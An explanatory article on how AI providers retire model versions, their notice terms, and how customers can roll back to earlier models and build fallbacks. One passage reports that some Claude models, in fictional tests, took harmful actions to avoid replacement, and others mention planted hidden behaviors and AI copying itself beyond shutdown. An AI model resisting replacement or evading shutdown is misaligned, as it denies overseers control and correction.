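# Deprecation Windows and Preserved Model Versions as Rollback Options

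## What it means to fall back on an earlier model

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models release new ones every few months and keep some of the old ones running for a while. Most customers use an old model only until they have moved to its successor, but it matters more when the developer has to withdraw its newest model at short notice. In June 2026, after a government order, Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers and left the rest of its models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). People who lose a model in this way need a substitute, and the nearest one is usually an earlier model from the same company. Moving them back to it is a rollback, and the model that takes over is the fallback model.

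### Versions, and how customers reach them

A model consists of its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and the software that uses them to produce answers. Further training changes the weights, which can change the model's answer to the same question. Developers therefore give each fixed version, or snapshot, its own name, often with a date in it. For example, claude-opus-4-5-20251101 refers to one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Some undated names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot, while others are only a second name for the same snapshot. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, where the company announces retirements, lists claude-opus-4-5 as a second name for claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and both names will stop working on the same day in January 2027. Programmers pin a version by writing its dated name into their software, so that it always requests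 that snapshot.

Customers reach a model in one of three ways. Most people use a chat app such as ChatGPT, where the company decides which models appear in the menu. Businesses that build AI into their own products use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a named model and receive answers. Others buy access through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock.

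A model can disappear from one of these channels and stay in another. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it in the API, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (2026). OpenAI has since set the API shutdown for 1 April 2027, so companies that built products on the model can keep using it for about a year after ChatGPT users lost it. Amazon also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and Google sets them for the Claude models it manages on its cloud. These dates can differ from Anthropic's.

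In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 models as active, five of them versions of Claude Opus. There are several partly because the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines differ in size and price, and partly because older generations remain available alongside newer ones. A business that has fitted its instructions and checks to one model needs time to test whether the next one does the job as well, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its notice periods. Some users also prefer an older model to a more capable new one.

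Cost limits how many earlier models a company keeps available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public are roughly proportional to the number served. OpenAI gave a similar reason late in 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, OpenAI will generally retire models that are two generations back to free computing capacity for newer ones. The stock of earlier models therefore depends largely on a routine decision about capacity, which a company can make without considering emergencies.

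### From release to retirement

Anthropic divides the life of a model into four stages. It fully supports and recommends active models. Legacy models get no more updates and may be deprecated later. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it stops recommending it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date, but the model still works until then. After retirement, requests to the model fail, and the Claude API returns a 404 ("not found") error. OpenAI uses three stages, active, deprecated and shutdown. The notice period between deprecation and retirement ranges from about two weeks to six months or more, depending on the company and the kind of model.

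Practice differs slightly from these definitions. In early December 2026, none of the 25 models in Anthropic's table was labeled legacy, and Claude Mythos Preview had been deprecated since June without a retirement date.

Anthropic notified developers on 30 June 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3, and retired it on 5 January 2026. This gave customers half a year to test a successor and change their software. Claude Opus 3 was the first Anthropic model to go through what *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls a full retirement process.

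A withdrawal, the unplanned removal of a model for reasons of safety, law or quality, prevents most of this preparation. OpenAI advises customers facing a retirement to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. After a withdrawal, nobody outside the company can make that comparison because one of the models is gone. Planned retirement moves customers to a newer model that the developer recommends and has written migration guides for, whereas withdrawal of the newest model sends them back to one that the developer may already be preparing to retire.

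The companies' published schemes barely cover this second kind of ending. Neither Anthropic's four stages nor OpenAI's three include one for a suspended model, though OpenAI reserves the right to move faster than its notice periods where safety or compliance requires it. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing AI models in use, has a similar gap. It lists four actions for which a provider should have documented procedures: slowing down access, suspending a particular customer, deprecating a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Removing one version overnight while the others keep running falls somewhere between the last two. The paper includes rollback, but as the last step in a procedure for testing updates.

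### In service, stored or deleted

Whether and how quickly an old model can take over depends on whether it is in service, stored, or deleted. A model in service is running on a provider's servers and answering requests. Deprecated models remain in service until their retirement date. A stored model's developer has kept its weights as files, but no server has them loaded, so somebody must find computers for the model and start it before customers can use it. A deleted model has no surviving copy of its weights. Its developer could train a replacement, but that would be a different model.

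Tom's Guide reports that retired models are almost never deleted, although the only storage promise it cites is Anthropic's. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It says this is partly so that it can make past models available again. OpenAI's documentation suggests that the company also keeps some old weights. After a model is shut down, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but some developers may be able to keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity.

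Anthropic has also kept a retired model, Claude Opus 3, in service. The Decoder reports that the company normally shuts older models down entirely because of the expense, but made an exception for Opus 3, which was popular, and has not made a similar commitment for later models.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, do not fit this scheme. Once Meta has released the weights of a Llama model, copies exist on computers that Meta does not control. Users can still fall back on such a model after its developer stops offering it, but the developer cannot withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

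Outsiders can hardly confirm that a model has been deleted. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the weights of the leading open models come to only about one terabyte, which is easy to copy. A state that had deleted a dangerous model might have no way to prove this to its rivals. A forgotten copy would be lucky for someone who needs a fallback, but it is the main problem for someone who wants a dangerous model gone.

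### The dependence argument and the reply to it

Earlier models matter partly because of an older debate in AI safety about whether people could switch off a system that had become dangerous. The system might resist, or people might be unable to cope with the consequences of shutting it down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, warns that if AI became part of power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, people might be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilization.

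A company can become dependent on an AI model without anyone planning it. It hands a task to the model because the model is cheaper or better, and after a while it no longer has the staff or software that did the task before. Other companies come to rely on the model's output. If a fault then appears, switching the model off causes a large, certain and immediate loss, while the harm from continuing to use it may be uncertain and may fall on someone else. The developer also loses money when the model is switched off. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the danger of superhuman AI, emphasizes how hard it is to get companies to turn off their revenue.

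O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, expected models to become harder to withdraw as more people used them and put them to more sensitive uses. They cited two early withdrawals that had been easy. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days, before either had many dependent users. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they show that the age of a model matters. If a fault comes to light in the first week, customers still remember how to work without the model. Withdrawing it for the same fault after a year would meet far more resistance. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the option of restraining it, and classes that dependence as difficult to reverse.

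Falling back on an earlier model means withdrawing only the newest one. A bank that was using the newest model can return to the one it used a few months earlier. It loses the improvements between the two versions and has the trouble of switching, but this should disrupt it much less than having no model at all. The developer keeps most of its revenue, so both have less reason to fight the withdrawal.

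O'Brien and colleagues sketched such a response in 2023. In their example, a developer finds someone using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to an approved list of safety-critical users and moves everyone else to "a last-gen AI model" until it has fixed the problem. For customers who cannot tolerate an interruption, they wanted developers to agree on the fallback beforehand and write it into contracts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that handing decisions to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of human control, because people may still have alternatives to replace it with. Similarly, Barnett's proposal for an international halt would stop the training of more powerful models but let existing ones run, so the economy would keep the AI it already had.

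Rollback does not help against a system that has already copied itself to other computers, which is the main fear in *Can we just pull the plug?*, or when the harm comes from AI models in general. Even where dependence is the only obstacle, somebody has to maintain the ability to roll back. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a set of safety constraints under which deployers must not create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If such dependencies arise anyway, the model must stop taking actions that bear on safety until the deployers have restored the ability to roll back.

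### Four conditions

For the reply to hold in a given case, four things have to be true:

1. An earlier version, outside the scope of whatever order or decision removed the newer one, is in service, or its developer can restart it soon enough to be useful.
2. The customers' software can reach that version.
3. The earlier version can do the work that customers had given to the newer one.
4. The earlier version lacks the fault that caused the withdrawal.

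The developer mostly controls whether an earlier model remains available, and the capacity decisions described above put steady pressure on that availability. Access depends as much on the customer. A suitable predecessor may be running on the same servers, but a program that requests the withdrawn model will get an error until someone changes the model name in the code, unless the program was set up in advance to try another model.

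Whether an older model can do the work depends on the task. A customer who moved an existing job to the new model last month can probably move it back, but one who started a job because the new model was the first that could do it has no earlier model to use. O'Brien and colleagues also include ordinary software and human operators among their fallbacks for safety-critical customers, and did not assume that an earlier model would always be enough. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they thought limiting AI's role in the first place might be wiser than relying on any fallback.

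The last condition is easy to overlook because an earlier model sounds safer. It is safer if the problem is a dangerous ability that only the new model has, but the two models may share training methods, safety filters or a weakness that nobody had noticed in the older one. The 2023 framework allows for this by letting full market removal cover one or more previous versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, attackers use a leaked model from another company to break through a developer's filters. The developer removes its own model, and the authorities then meet to discuss whether other companies must also withdraw their models or roll them back.

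When a model is withdrawn because of something it can do, the need for a capable substitute conflicts with the need for a safe one. The closer an older model comes to matching the withdrawn one, the less disruption customers face, but the more likely it is to have the same dangerous ability.

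## How long old models stay in service after a new one arrives

Customers can roll back to an earlier model only while someone still runs it. Some large providers publish terms that promise a set number of days' notice before retiring a model, others promise a minimum length of service, and Google sets no general minimum for either. In practice, companies have sometimes done more than they promised and sometimes less.

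### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for image generators and specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding. It may retire preview models, which it advises against using for critical work, with as little as two weeks' notice. These terms don't guarantee a minimum service life, so OpenAI could announce a generally available model's retirement a week after releasing it and shut it down six months later.

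Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For each active model, it also lists the earliest date it expects to retire it, which for recent models is one year after release. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026 and should run until at least 22 September 2027. Anthropic labels these dates "tentative", so they are weaker than a contract. The notice period can also fall within the first year. Anthropic told customers in June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and retired it in August on its first anniversary.

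Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and others through Microsoft Foundry, a catalog in its Azure cloud. Under its May 2026 terms, it sets a finished model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, although some outside developers set a shorter life of 12 months. Microsoft reminds customers at least 60 days before retirement, or 30 days for previews. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead, because better models may appear in the meantime. Azure's government clouds, by contrast, usually offer a single version of each model and keep the old one for only 30 days after its successor arrives. A public agency that finds a fault in the new version six weeks after the switch would usually have no earlier version to return to.

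Amazon Web Services (AWS) changed its terms for Amazon Bedrock in September 2026. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model that launched on Bedrock before 7 September stays there for at least 12 months, and for at least six months after AWS gives it "Legacy" (deprecated) status. For later launches, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's card, which gives a Legacy period of six months for most models and 45 days for others. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows the company's own terms and has no separate minimum on Bedrock.

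Google sells its Gemini models through the Gemini API and through Google Cloud. The June 2026 edition of Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which some models might be shut down. Google promises to announce the exact dates in advance but does not commit to a specific notice period. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new users one month before retirement. Its older models often ran for exactly a year, as both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

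Most of these minimums have an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance also covers GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it has compliance or security problems. In the August 2026 edition of *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November. Anthropic has no written exception to its 60-day minimum. It still disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within three days of their release, but it has since listed both as active, so its retirement rules never applied.

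A company needs some exception like this so that it doesn't have to keep a dangerous model running for six months to honor a notice period. But the exception covers older models too, so if the problem also affects the model customers would return to, the company can remove that one just as quickly.

### Who can still use a model near its end

Whether a customer can roll back to an old model depends on who may still use it as well as how long it runs. Several providers bar new customers from a model well before retiring it, but they define new customers differently. AWS bars them as soon as a Bedrock model enters its Legacy period, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch but counts an Azure subscription as existing if it has ever deployed that version. If two companies moved to a new model a month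 ago and now want to go back, the one on Azure could deploy the old version again, but the one on Bedrock may have lost access. A Bedrock customer who wants to keep an old model available for rollback would therefore benefit from sending it occasional requests.

Some customers can pay to keep using an old model. On Bedrock, models from before September 2026 spend at least three months in Legacy and then enter "public extended access". The model's developer sets the price during this period, and AWS warns customers to expect an increase. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog, gives the extended rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $30 per million output tokens. After the final date, a model stays available on Bedrock only through a private arrangement with its developer.

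In OpenAI's own API, the equivalent after a shutdown is dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for one customer. Developers have to ask the sales team for it, and OpenAI doesn't publish the price or conditions. That could work for a large customer who starts months ahead, but a customer who loses a newer model overnight would have to negotiate while the service was already down.

Microsoft refuses extensions to individual customers. Google has granted one to all customers. On 14 September 2026, it postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The announcement came 18 days before the original date, so customers who had prepared in time had probably already done the work. Anthropic does not advertise a paid extension.

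Retirement poses a separate difficulty for customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning they have trained it further on their own examples, such as thousands of past support tickets. The resulting model exists nowhere else, and it works only while the provider keeps running the base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. A company that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose that model eight days later, by which time it can no longer use the platform to train a replacement on a newer base model.

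Microsoft is more lenient with the same models, letting customers run their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's planned retirement date. On Bedrock, customers who customized a model before it entered Legacy can keep using the customized version and create new deployments of it, but cannot start new fine-tuning jobs.

### Promises and practice

The table compares the terms with what companies announced for eleven models. If a model's name includes a date, the table uses that as the release date. Models can go on sale somewhat later, so some service lives in the table are a few weeks too long. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 has 1 October 2025 in its name, but Anthropic guaranteed it until 15 October 2026.

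| Model | Release | Notice | Announced end of service | Notice period (days) | Service life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 676 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 427 |
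| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 447 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 640 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 491 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 532 |
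| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 142 |

Anthropic has kept to its minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but now gives hardly any more than that. Claude Opus 3 got six months' notice. The seven models whose retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 each got 60 to 62 days, so it makes sense for customers to plan on two months.

OpenAI followed its six-month minimum with GPT-5 and o3, which got exactly six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions only three months, although the minimum had been in force since at least August. These four models are not previews, and they do not resemble the chat, coding and research variants that OpenAI lists as entitled to three months. OpenAI included them among dozens of others in its deprecation table, with a recommended replacement but no safety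 or compliance reason.

One developer complained in a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The forum's index showed no replies to the thread by 23 November. In another thread, developers asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a newer model behaved like it. They had some warning, because OpenAI (2026) had removed both models from ChatGPT in February, but the company announced no change to the API then. In July, a forum member who tracked the shutdowns still counted both among the models with no end date, though he expected OpenAI to add more shutdowns with only three months' notice.

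Members of that forum had argued about fallbacks before, after OpenAI emailed customers in April 2026 with a long list of models that it would shut down in July and October. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one developer objected to the "repeated loss of stable fallback paths", in ChatGPT and then in the API. Another had spent a lot of time on fine-tuned models that were now on the list. Others pointed out that the email listed a text-search model that OpenAI was keeping, and gave an October shutdown date for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already shut down in March. Mistakes like these make a notice period less useful, because customers may not be able to tell which models the notice covers.

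Providers have sometimes given more notice before retiring preview models than their terms require. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.5 Preview in 2025, although its current terms would allow two weeks.

Google's customers had the least predictable experience. In June 2026 Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google restricted the 2.5 models on 18 September to people who had already used them. It also said the models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. Google then deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November, giving customers 29 days before it planned to start sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. The switch required some customers to change their code.

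Gemini 3.5 Flash had no notice period. When Google announced the model's deprecation on 8 October 2026, 142 days after its release, Google was already sending its requests to a newer version. Google did the same with Gemini 3.7 Flash that day. It left Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash running, so a customer with a problem in 3.8 could still go back to 3.6 but not to 3.7.

AWS has also departed from its six-month Legacy period, at least in some regions. It lists several older Claude models in Asia, Canada, Brazil, Switzerland and Britain as entering Legacy in October 2026 and ending in November, 31 to 43 days later. Claude 3 Haiku had a full six months in AWS's largest regions.

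GPT-4.1 had different end dates in different channels. It left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. GitHub announced in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) that it would drop the model from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 June, with 25 days' notice. In June, Microsoft planned to retire it on Azure on 14 October. On that day, OpenAI gave its own customers three more months. Claude models can stay available on a cloud platform after they end on Anthropic's own API. Claude Opus 4.1 ended on the API in August 2026 but continues on Bedrock until 8 January 2027. A company that wants to know whether it has a fallback therefore needs the dates for the channel it uses.

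### Why companies retire models

Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, and it says that cost grows with the number of models it serves. If a company releases a new version of a model every *r* days and keeps each one in service for *L* days, it serves about *L*/*r* versions on any given day.

Counting back a year from the guaranteed dates puts Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between 5 February and 22 September 2026. The gaps between releases were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. With a service life *L* of 365 days and an average gap *r* of 57 days, *L*/*r* is about 6.4. On 3 December 2026, six versions of Opus were in service: these five and Opus 4.5, which had seven weeks left.

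The estimate works well only when releases are regular, but it explains why the table shows Anthropic running more Opus models at once, even though it keeps each one for much less time than it kept Opus 3. The gap between Opus 3 and Opus 4 was about 440 days, so with a service life of 676 days, only one or two versions were in service at a time. Releases have since sped up far more than service lives have shrunk.

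If cost is proportional to the number of versions, it is also proportional to *L*/*r*. A company that releases twice as often must either pay twice as much to keep its old models or halve the time it keeps them. Anthropic cannot keep a model for less than the year it guarantees, so if it released a new Opus every month, it would have to run about 12 at once.

Anthropic gives no figures for its claim, which is probably truer of some costs than of others. Each model needs computers loaded with its weights, some spare capacity for busy hours, and engineers to keep it working as the software around it changes. These costs remain after most customers have left, so an old model with few users is expensive per request. By contrast, when a customer moves from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the cost of answering their requests moves too. If most of the money goes on answering requests, total cost would rise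 more slowly than the number of models.

Other companies give similar reasons. Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to keep enough capacity for both old and new uses. OpenAI said usage was declining for a group of models it deprecated in 2025, and in its April 2026 email it cited reliability and a simpler choice of models. One forum member replied that removing models people had relied on for years achieved "the exact opposite".

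Companies also have reasons to keep old models. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on why the company had not yet deprecated o3-mini after releasing its successor, o4-mini. Sanders thought o4-mini was much better, but said a new model will inevitably do worse on some customers' tasks, especially where they had tuned their prompts to the old model's quirks. He did not want to force developers to change models every few months. OpenAI kept o3-mini for another 18 months and scheduled both models to shut down on the same day, 23 October 2026.

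Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has drawbacks. Customers lose models they value, and researchers can no longer study the retired models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models have taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other means of objecting, and Anthropic thinks gentler retirement practices might reduce this risk. More speculatively, it considers that retirement might matter to the models themselves. It does not list the loss of a fallback among these drawbacks.

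### How late a fault can come to light

Whether the previous version is still running when customers need it depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. Suppose a fault enters with a new version and somebody finds it *D* days after that version's release. If the version before it came out *g* days earlier, then it is *g* + *D* days old on the day of discovery. It is still in service only if

*g* + *D* < *L*

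where *L* is the service life of the older version.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 easily passes this test, although a government order caused it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Claude Opus 4.8, the nearest earlier model, had come out 12 days before Fable 5 and had 350 days of its guaranteed year left. Five earlier versions of Opus were also running. One of them, Opus 4, was three days from retirement, and Anthropic's records show that it retired on 15 June, the date announced in April.

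A fault that stays hidden for longer may be found only after Anthropic has retired the previous version. Suppose someone discovered on 3 December 2026 that a serious fault had entered with Claude Opus 4.5. The version before it, Opus 4.1, came out on 5 August 2025 and would have been 485 days old by then, but Anthropic had retired it after 365 days. To return to it on Anthropic's own service, customers would have needed to find the fault before 5 August 2026.

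A fault can stay hidden for at most *L* − *g* before the previous version is retired. With a service life *L* of a year and a gap *g* of 60 days between releases, that is 305 days, or about ten months. A fault found after three days leaves six earlier, sound versions running, one found after 180 days leaves three, and one found after 300 days leaves one. Testers may quickly find the dangerous abilities they look for, but a rare failure, or a hidden behavior planted by tampering with the training data, could take much longer to find.

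Faster releases help only if the company keeps its old models for as long as before. Suppose it can afford to run *n* versions at a time and releases a new one every *r* days. Each version then stays in service for *n* × *r* days, and customers have at most (*n* − 1) × *r* days to find a fault in a new version before the previous sound one is retired. With six versions, they have 300 days if releases come every 60 days, but only 150 if releases come every 30 days.

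Having six versions in service also gives little protection if they all have the same fault. In the imagined case, Opus 4.6 and its successors might all have inherited the problem from Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had happened to remove it from a later version, customers could switch to that version. Otherwise they would need a model from before November 2025, and few were left. Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, three days before the imagined discovery. The only older model still in service on Anthropic's own platform was Haiku 4.5, from its smallest and cheapest line. The guaranteed year for Haiku 4.5 had ended in October, so Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time.

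Some Bedrock customers would be better off. AWS was due to run Opus 4.1 until 8 January 2027 in three American regions, and Sonnet 4.5 until 8 April 2027. But both models had already entered Legacy status, so AWS would refuse access to companies that had never used them there, and perhaps to those that had stopped using them more than 15 days earlier.

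## How software selects a model version, and what happens when it disappears

An earlier model that is still running helps customers only if their software requests it. When a model becomes unavailable, the model name in the software determines whether the customer gets an error, an answer from a different model, or no interruption.

### From a name to a snapshot

A program that uses Claude to summarize a letter sends the Claude API a request containing the letter, some settings and a model name such as claude-opus-4-8. Anthropic's software looks up the name and passes the request to a server that has that model's weights loaded. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check the request for dangerous content. The model then calculates the probability of each possible next word, and sampling software picks one. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

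Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, since the 4.6 generation, a Claude model name without a date refers to one snapshot, not to the newest version as many developers assume. Any updated version gets a new name, so claude-opus-4-8 always refers to the same snapshot. Older Claude models also have short aliases, but these stay within one version, so claude-opus-4-5 never led to Opus 4.6. In 2025 Anthropic still offered aliases ending in "-latest", such as claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, and usually moved its aliases to a new release within a week. It recommended aliases for experiments and dated names for finished products.

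OpenAI has also stopped putting dates in the names of its main models. GPT-5.5 had both a dated name and an undated alias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists only one snapshot, gpt-5.6-sol, and a shorter alias, gpt-5.6, that points to it.

A provider can point an alias at a new model version without any action by the customer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 13 January 2026 the company pointed the names of several audio models, and of its video model Sora 2, at snapshots from December. It also listed the previous snapshots' dated names, so a developer who disliked the new version could go back by changing one line. Customers of chat-latest, an alias for the model currently in ChatGPT, have no such option. OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026, and did not name an earlier version to return to in the announcements.

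An alias does not always lead to the newest version. In June 2026 a member of OpenAI's developer forum listed the snapshots behind dozens of aliases in the thread *Clarification needed*. The alias gpt-4o still led to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI had released another in November 2024. A developer had started the thread after receiving notice that the dated version of GPT-5 mini, which he used, would be shut down. He asked whether the undated name would keep working, partly because the recommended replacement cost more. It would not, because it was only an alias for the dated version. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

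On Google Cloud, an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Requesting a model by its specific name doesn't guarantee getting that model either. Since October, Google has been sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a newer version.

### Automatic upgrades on Microsoft's platform

Customers of Microsoft Foundry first create a deployment, which is their own named copy of the settings for a model, and their software asks for the deployment by that name. They can therefore change the model behind the name without editing the software. Each deployment also has an upgrade setting, for which Microsoft offers three values:

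- OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable moves the deployment whenever Microsoft chooses a new default version.
- OnceCurrentVersionExpired leaves it alone until its version retires, and then moves it.
- NoAutoUpgrade never moves it, so the deployment stops working when the version retires.

Customers who don't choose a setting may get the one that upgrades soonest. Gusain (2024) asked in *Version update* whether models update by themselves, and a Microsoft employee quoted documentation that gave OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable as the default. Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before a version becomes the default. Chalaba (2026) asked in *Azure Open AI model update* for the exact date a GPT-4o mini deployment would update, and a Microsoft moderator replied that there was no fixed public date.

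An automatic upgrade can move a customer to a very different model. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved the affected Standard deployments, which process requests in a single region, to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment anywhere before then, so customers could have tested the model on another type of deployment but not in the exact setup they were about to receive.

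The upgrade settings do not apply to every deployment. Microsoft moves or ends all deployments of a preview model when that model retires. Customers with provisioned deployments, who pay for reserved capacity, have to do the migration themselves. Microsoft can shift their traffic to a replacement in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime.

These settings only move a deployment to a newer version. Microsoft keeps the previous major version until its retirement date so that customers can switch back, but they have to make that switch themselves.

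The table summarizes what each kind of name does at a planned retirement.

| Name in the software | What answers | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | One fixed snapshot | Requests fail |
| claude-opus-4-8 | One fixed snapshot | Requests fail |
| gpt-5 | The snapshot of 7 August 2025 | Requests fail, as the alias ends with the snapshot |
| chat-latest | The current ChatGPT model | OpenAI points the alias at a newer model |
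| Google Cloud's auto-updated alias | The latest stable Gemini model | Google points the alias at a newer model |
| A Microsoft deployment | The version in its settings | It moves or fails, depending on the upgrade setting |

### Errors and silent changes

The Claude API returns a 404 error for a retired model, the same error it returns for a misspelled model name. Microsoft returns a 410 ("gone") error for retired models, which is slightly more informative. Repeating the request is useless in both cases, but many programs respond to any error by waiting and trying again, which is the right response to an overloaded server. Such a program may keep requesting a missing model for hours.

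The choice of name matters when a developer withdraws a model. In an invented example, an insurer uses a model to sort claim letters into urgent and routine, at 200 letters an hour, day and night. The insurer has recently moved from model A to its successor, model B, and rewritten its instructions to suit B. The developer withdraws B at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday and leaves A running.

If the insurer's software calls B by its fixed name, every request fails from 2 a.m. An engineer arrives at 8, changes the name to A, restores the old instructions and tests them, and the system works again at 9. By then 1,400 letters are waiting. The staff know which letters these are and can sort the most pressing by hand.

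If the software uses an alias and the developer leaves it pointing at B, the requests fail just as before. If the developer points the alias back at A, the system sorts letters all night, but A is now working from instructions written for B. Suppose A wrongly marks 2% of all letters as routine and nobody notices for three days. Then 288 urgent letters are in the wrong pile, and the staff don't know which ones.

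The insurer therefore loses seven hours of service with the fixed name, while with the alias it may get some wrong answers that are hard to find. A shop that uses AI to suggest product descriptions would probably prefer the alias, but an insurer or a hospital has more reason to prefer the fixed name.

The example also leaves out what happened before the withdrawal. An alias would have moved the insurer to B on the day the developer switched it, whether or not the insurer was ready. If the insurer had pinned A and waited a few weeks before moving, the withdrawal would not have affected it. Customers who pin an older model go without the new one's improvements, but they avoid faults found soon after its release.

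### Preparing a fallback

Customers can get most of the benefit of both choices by pinning a version and setting a fallback in case it fails.

The customer first has to know which models its software uses, which can be hard in a company with many programs. Anthropic lets customers download their usage broken down by model and by API key, the password that identifies each program. Software should also record which model answered each request. OpenAI's responses include the name of the specific version, so a customer who uses an alias can see when it switched to a different version. In the example, the insurer could have used such a log to find out when A took over and which letters to check again.

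The customer can then have a program check retirement dates. OpenAI's model list, which software can request, has an optional shutdown_date field for each model. Microsoft publishes similar data, but "Deprecated" in its documentation means that a model still works for existing customers, while in the data it means that the model has already retired. Microsoft advises checking the date as well, because the status can lag behind. These fields can warn a customer that its fallback model is about to retire, but they can't predict a withdrawal.

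The central step is an ordered list of models. For each request, the software would do the following:

1. Send the request to the first model on the list.
2. If the error is 404 or 410, go straight to the next model, using the instructions and settings tested for that model.
3. If the provider is overloaded, wait and try again, and go to the next model only if the problem persists. Since September 2026 OpenAI has used separate error codes for an overloaded model and for a customer whose traffic is growing too fast, and may state how long to wait.
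4. If the error is 400, which means that the request itself is faulty, stop and report it.
5. Record which model answered, and alert a person if it was not the first one.

The insurer's list would have B first and A second. The first letter after 2 a.m. would produce a 404 error, and A would sort it a moment later with its old instructions, without anyone needing to be awake. Providers document the errors for planned retirements, but a withdrawn model might return a different error, so it would be sensible for the software to try the next model after any error that persists.

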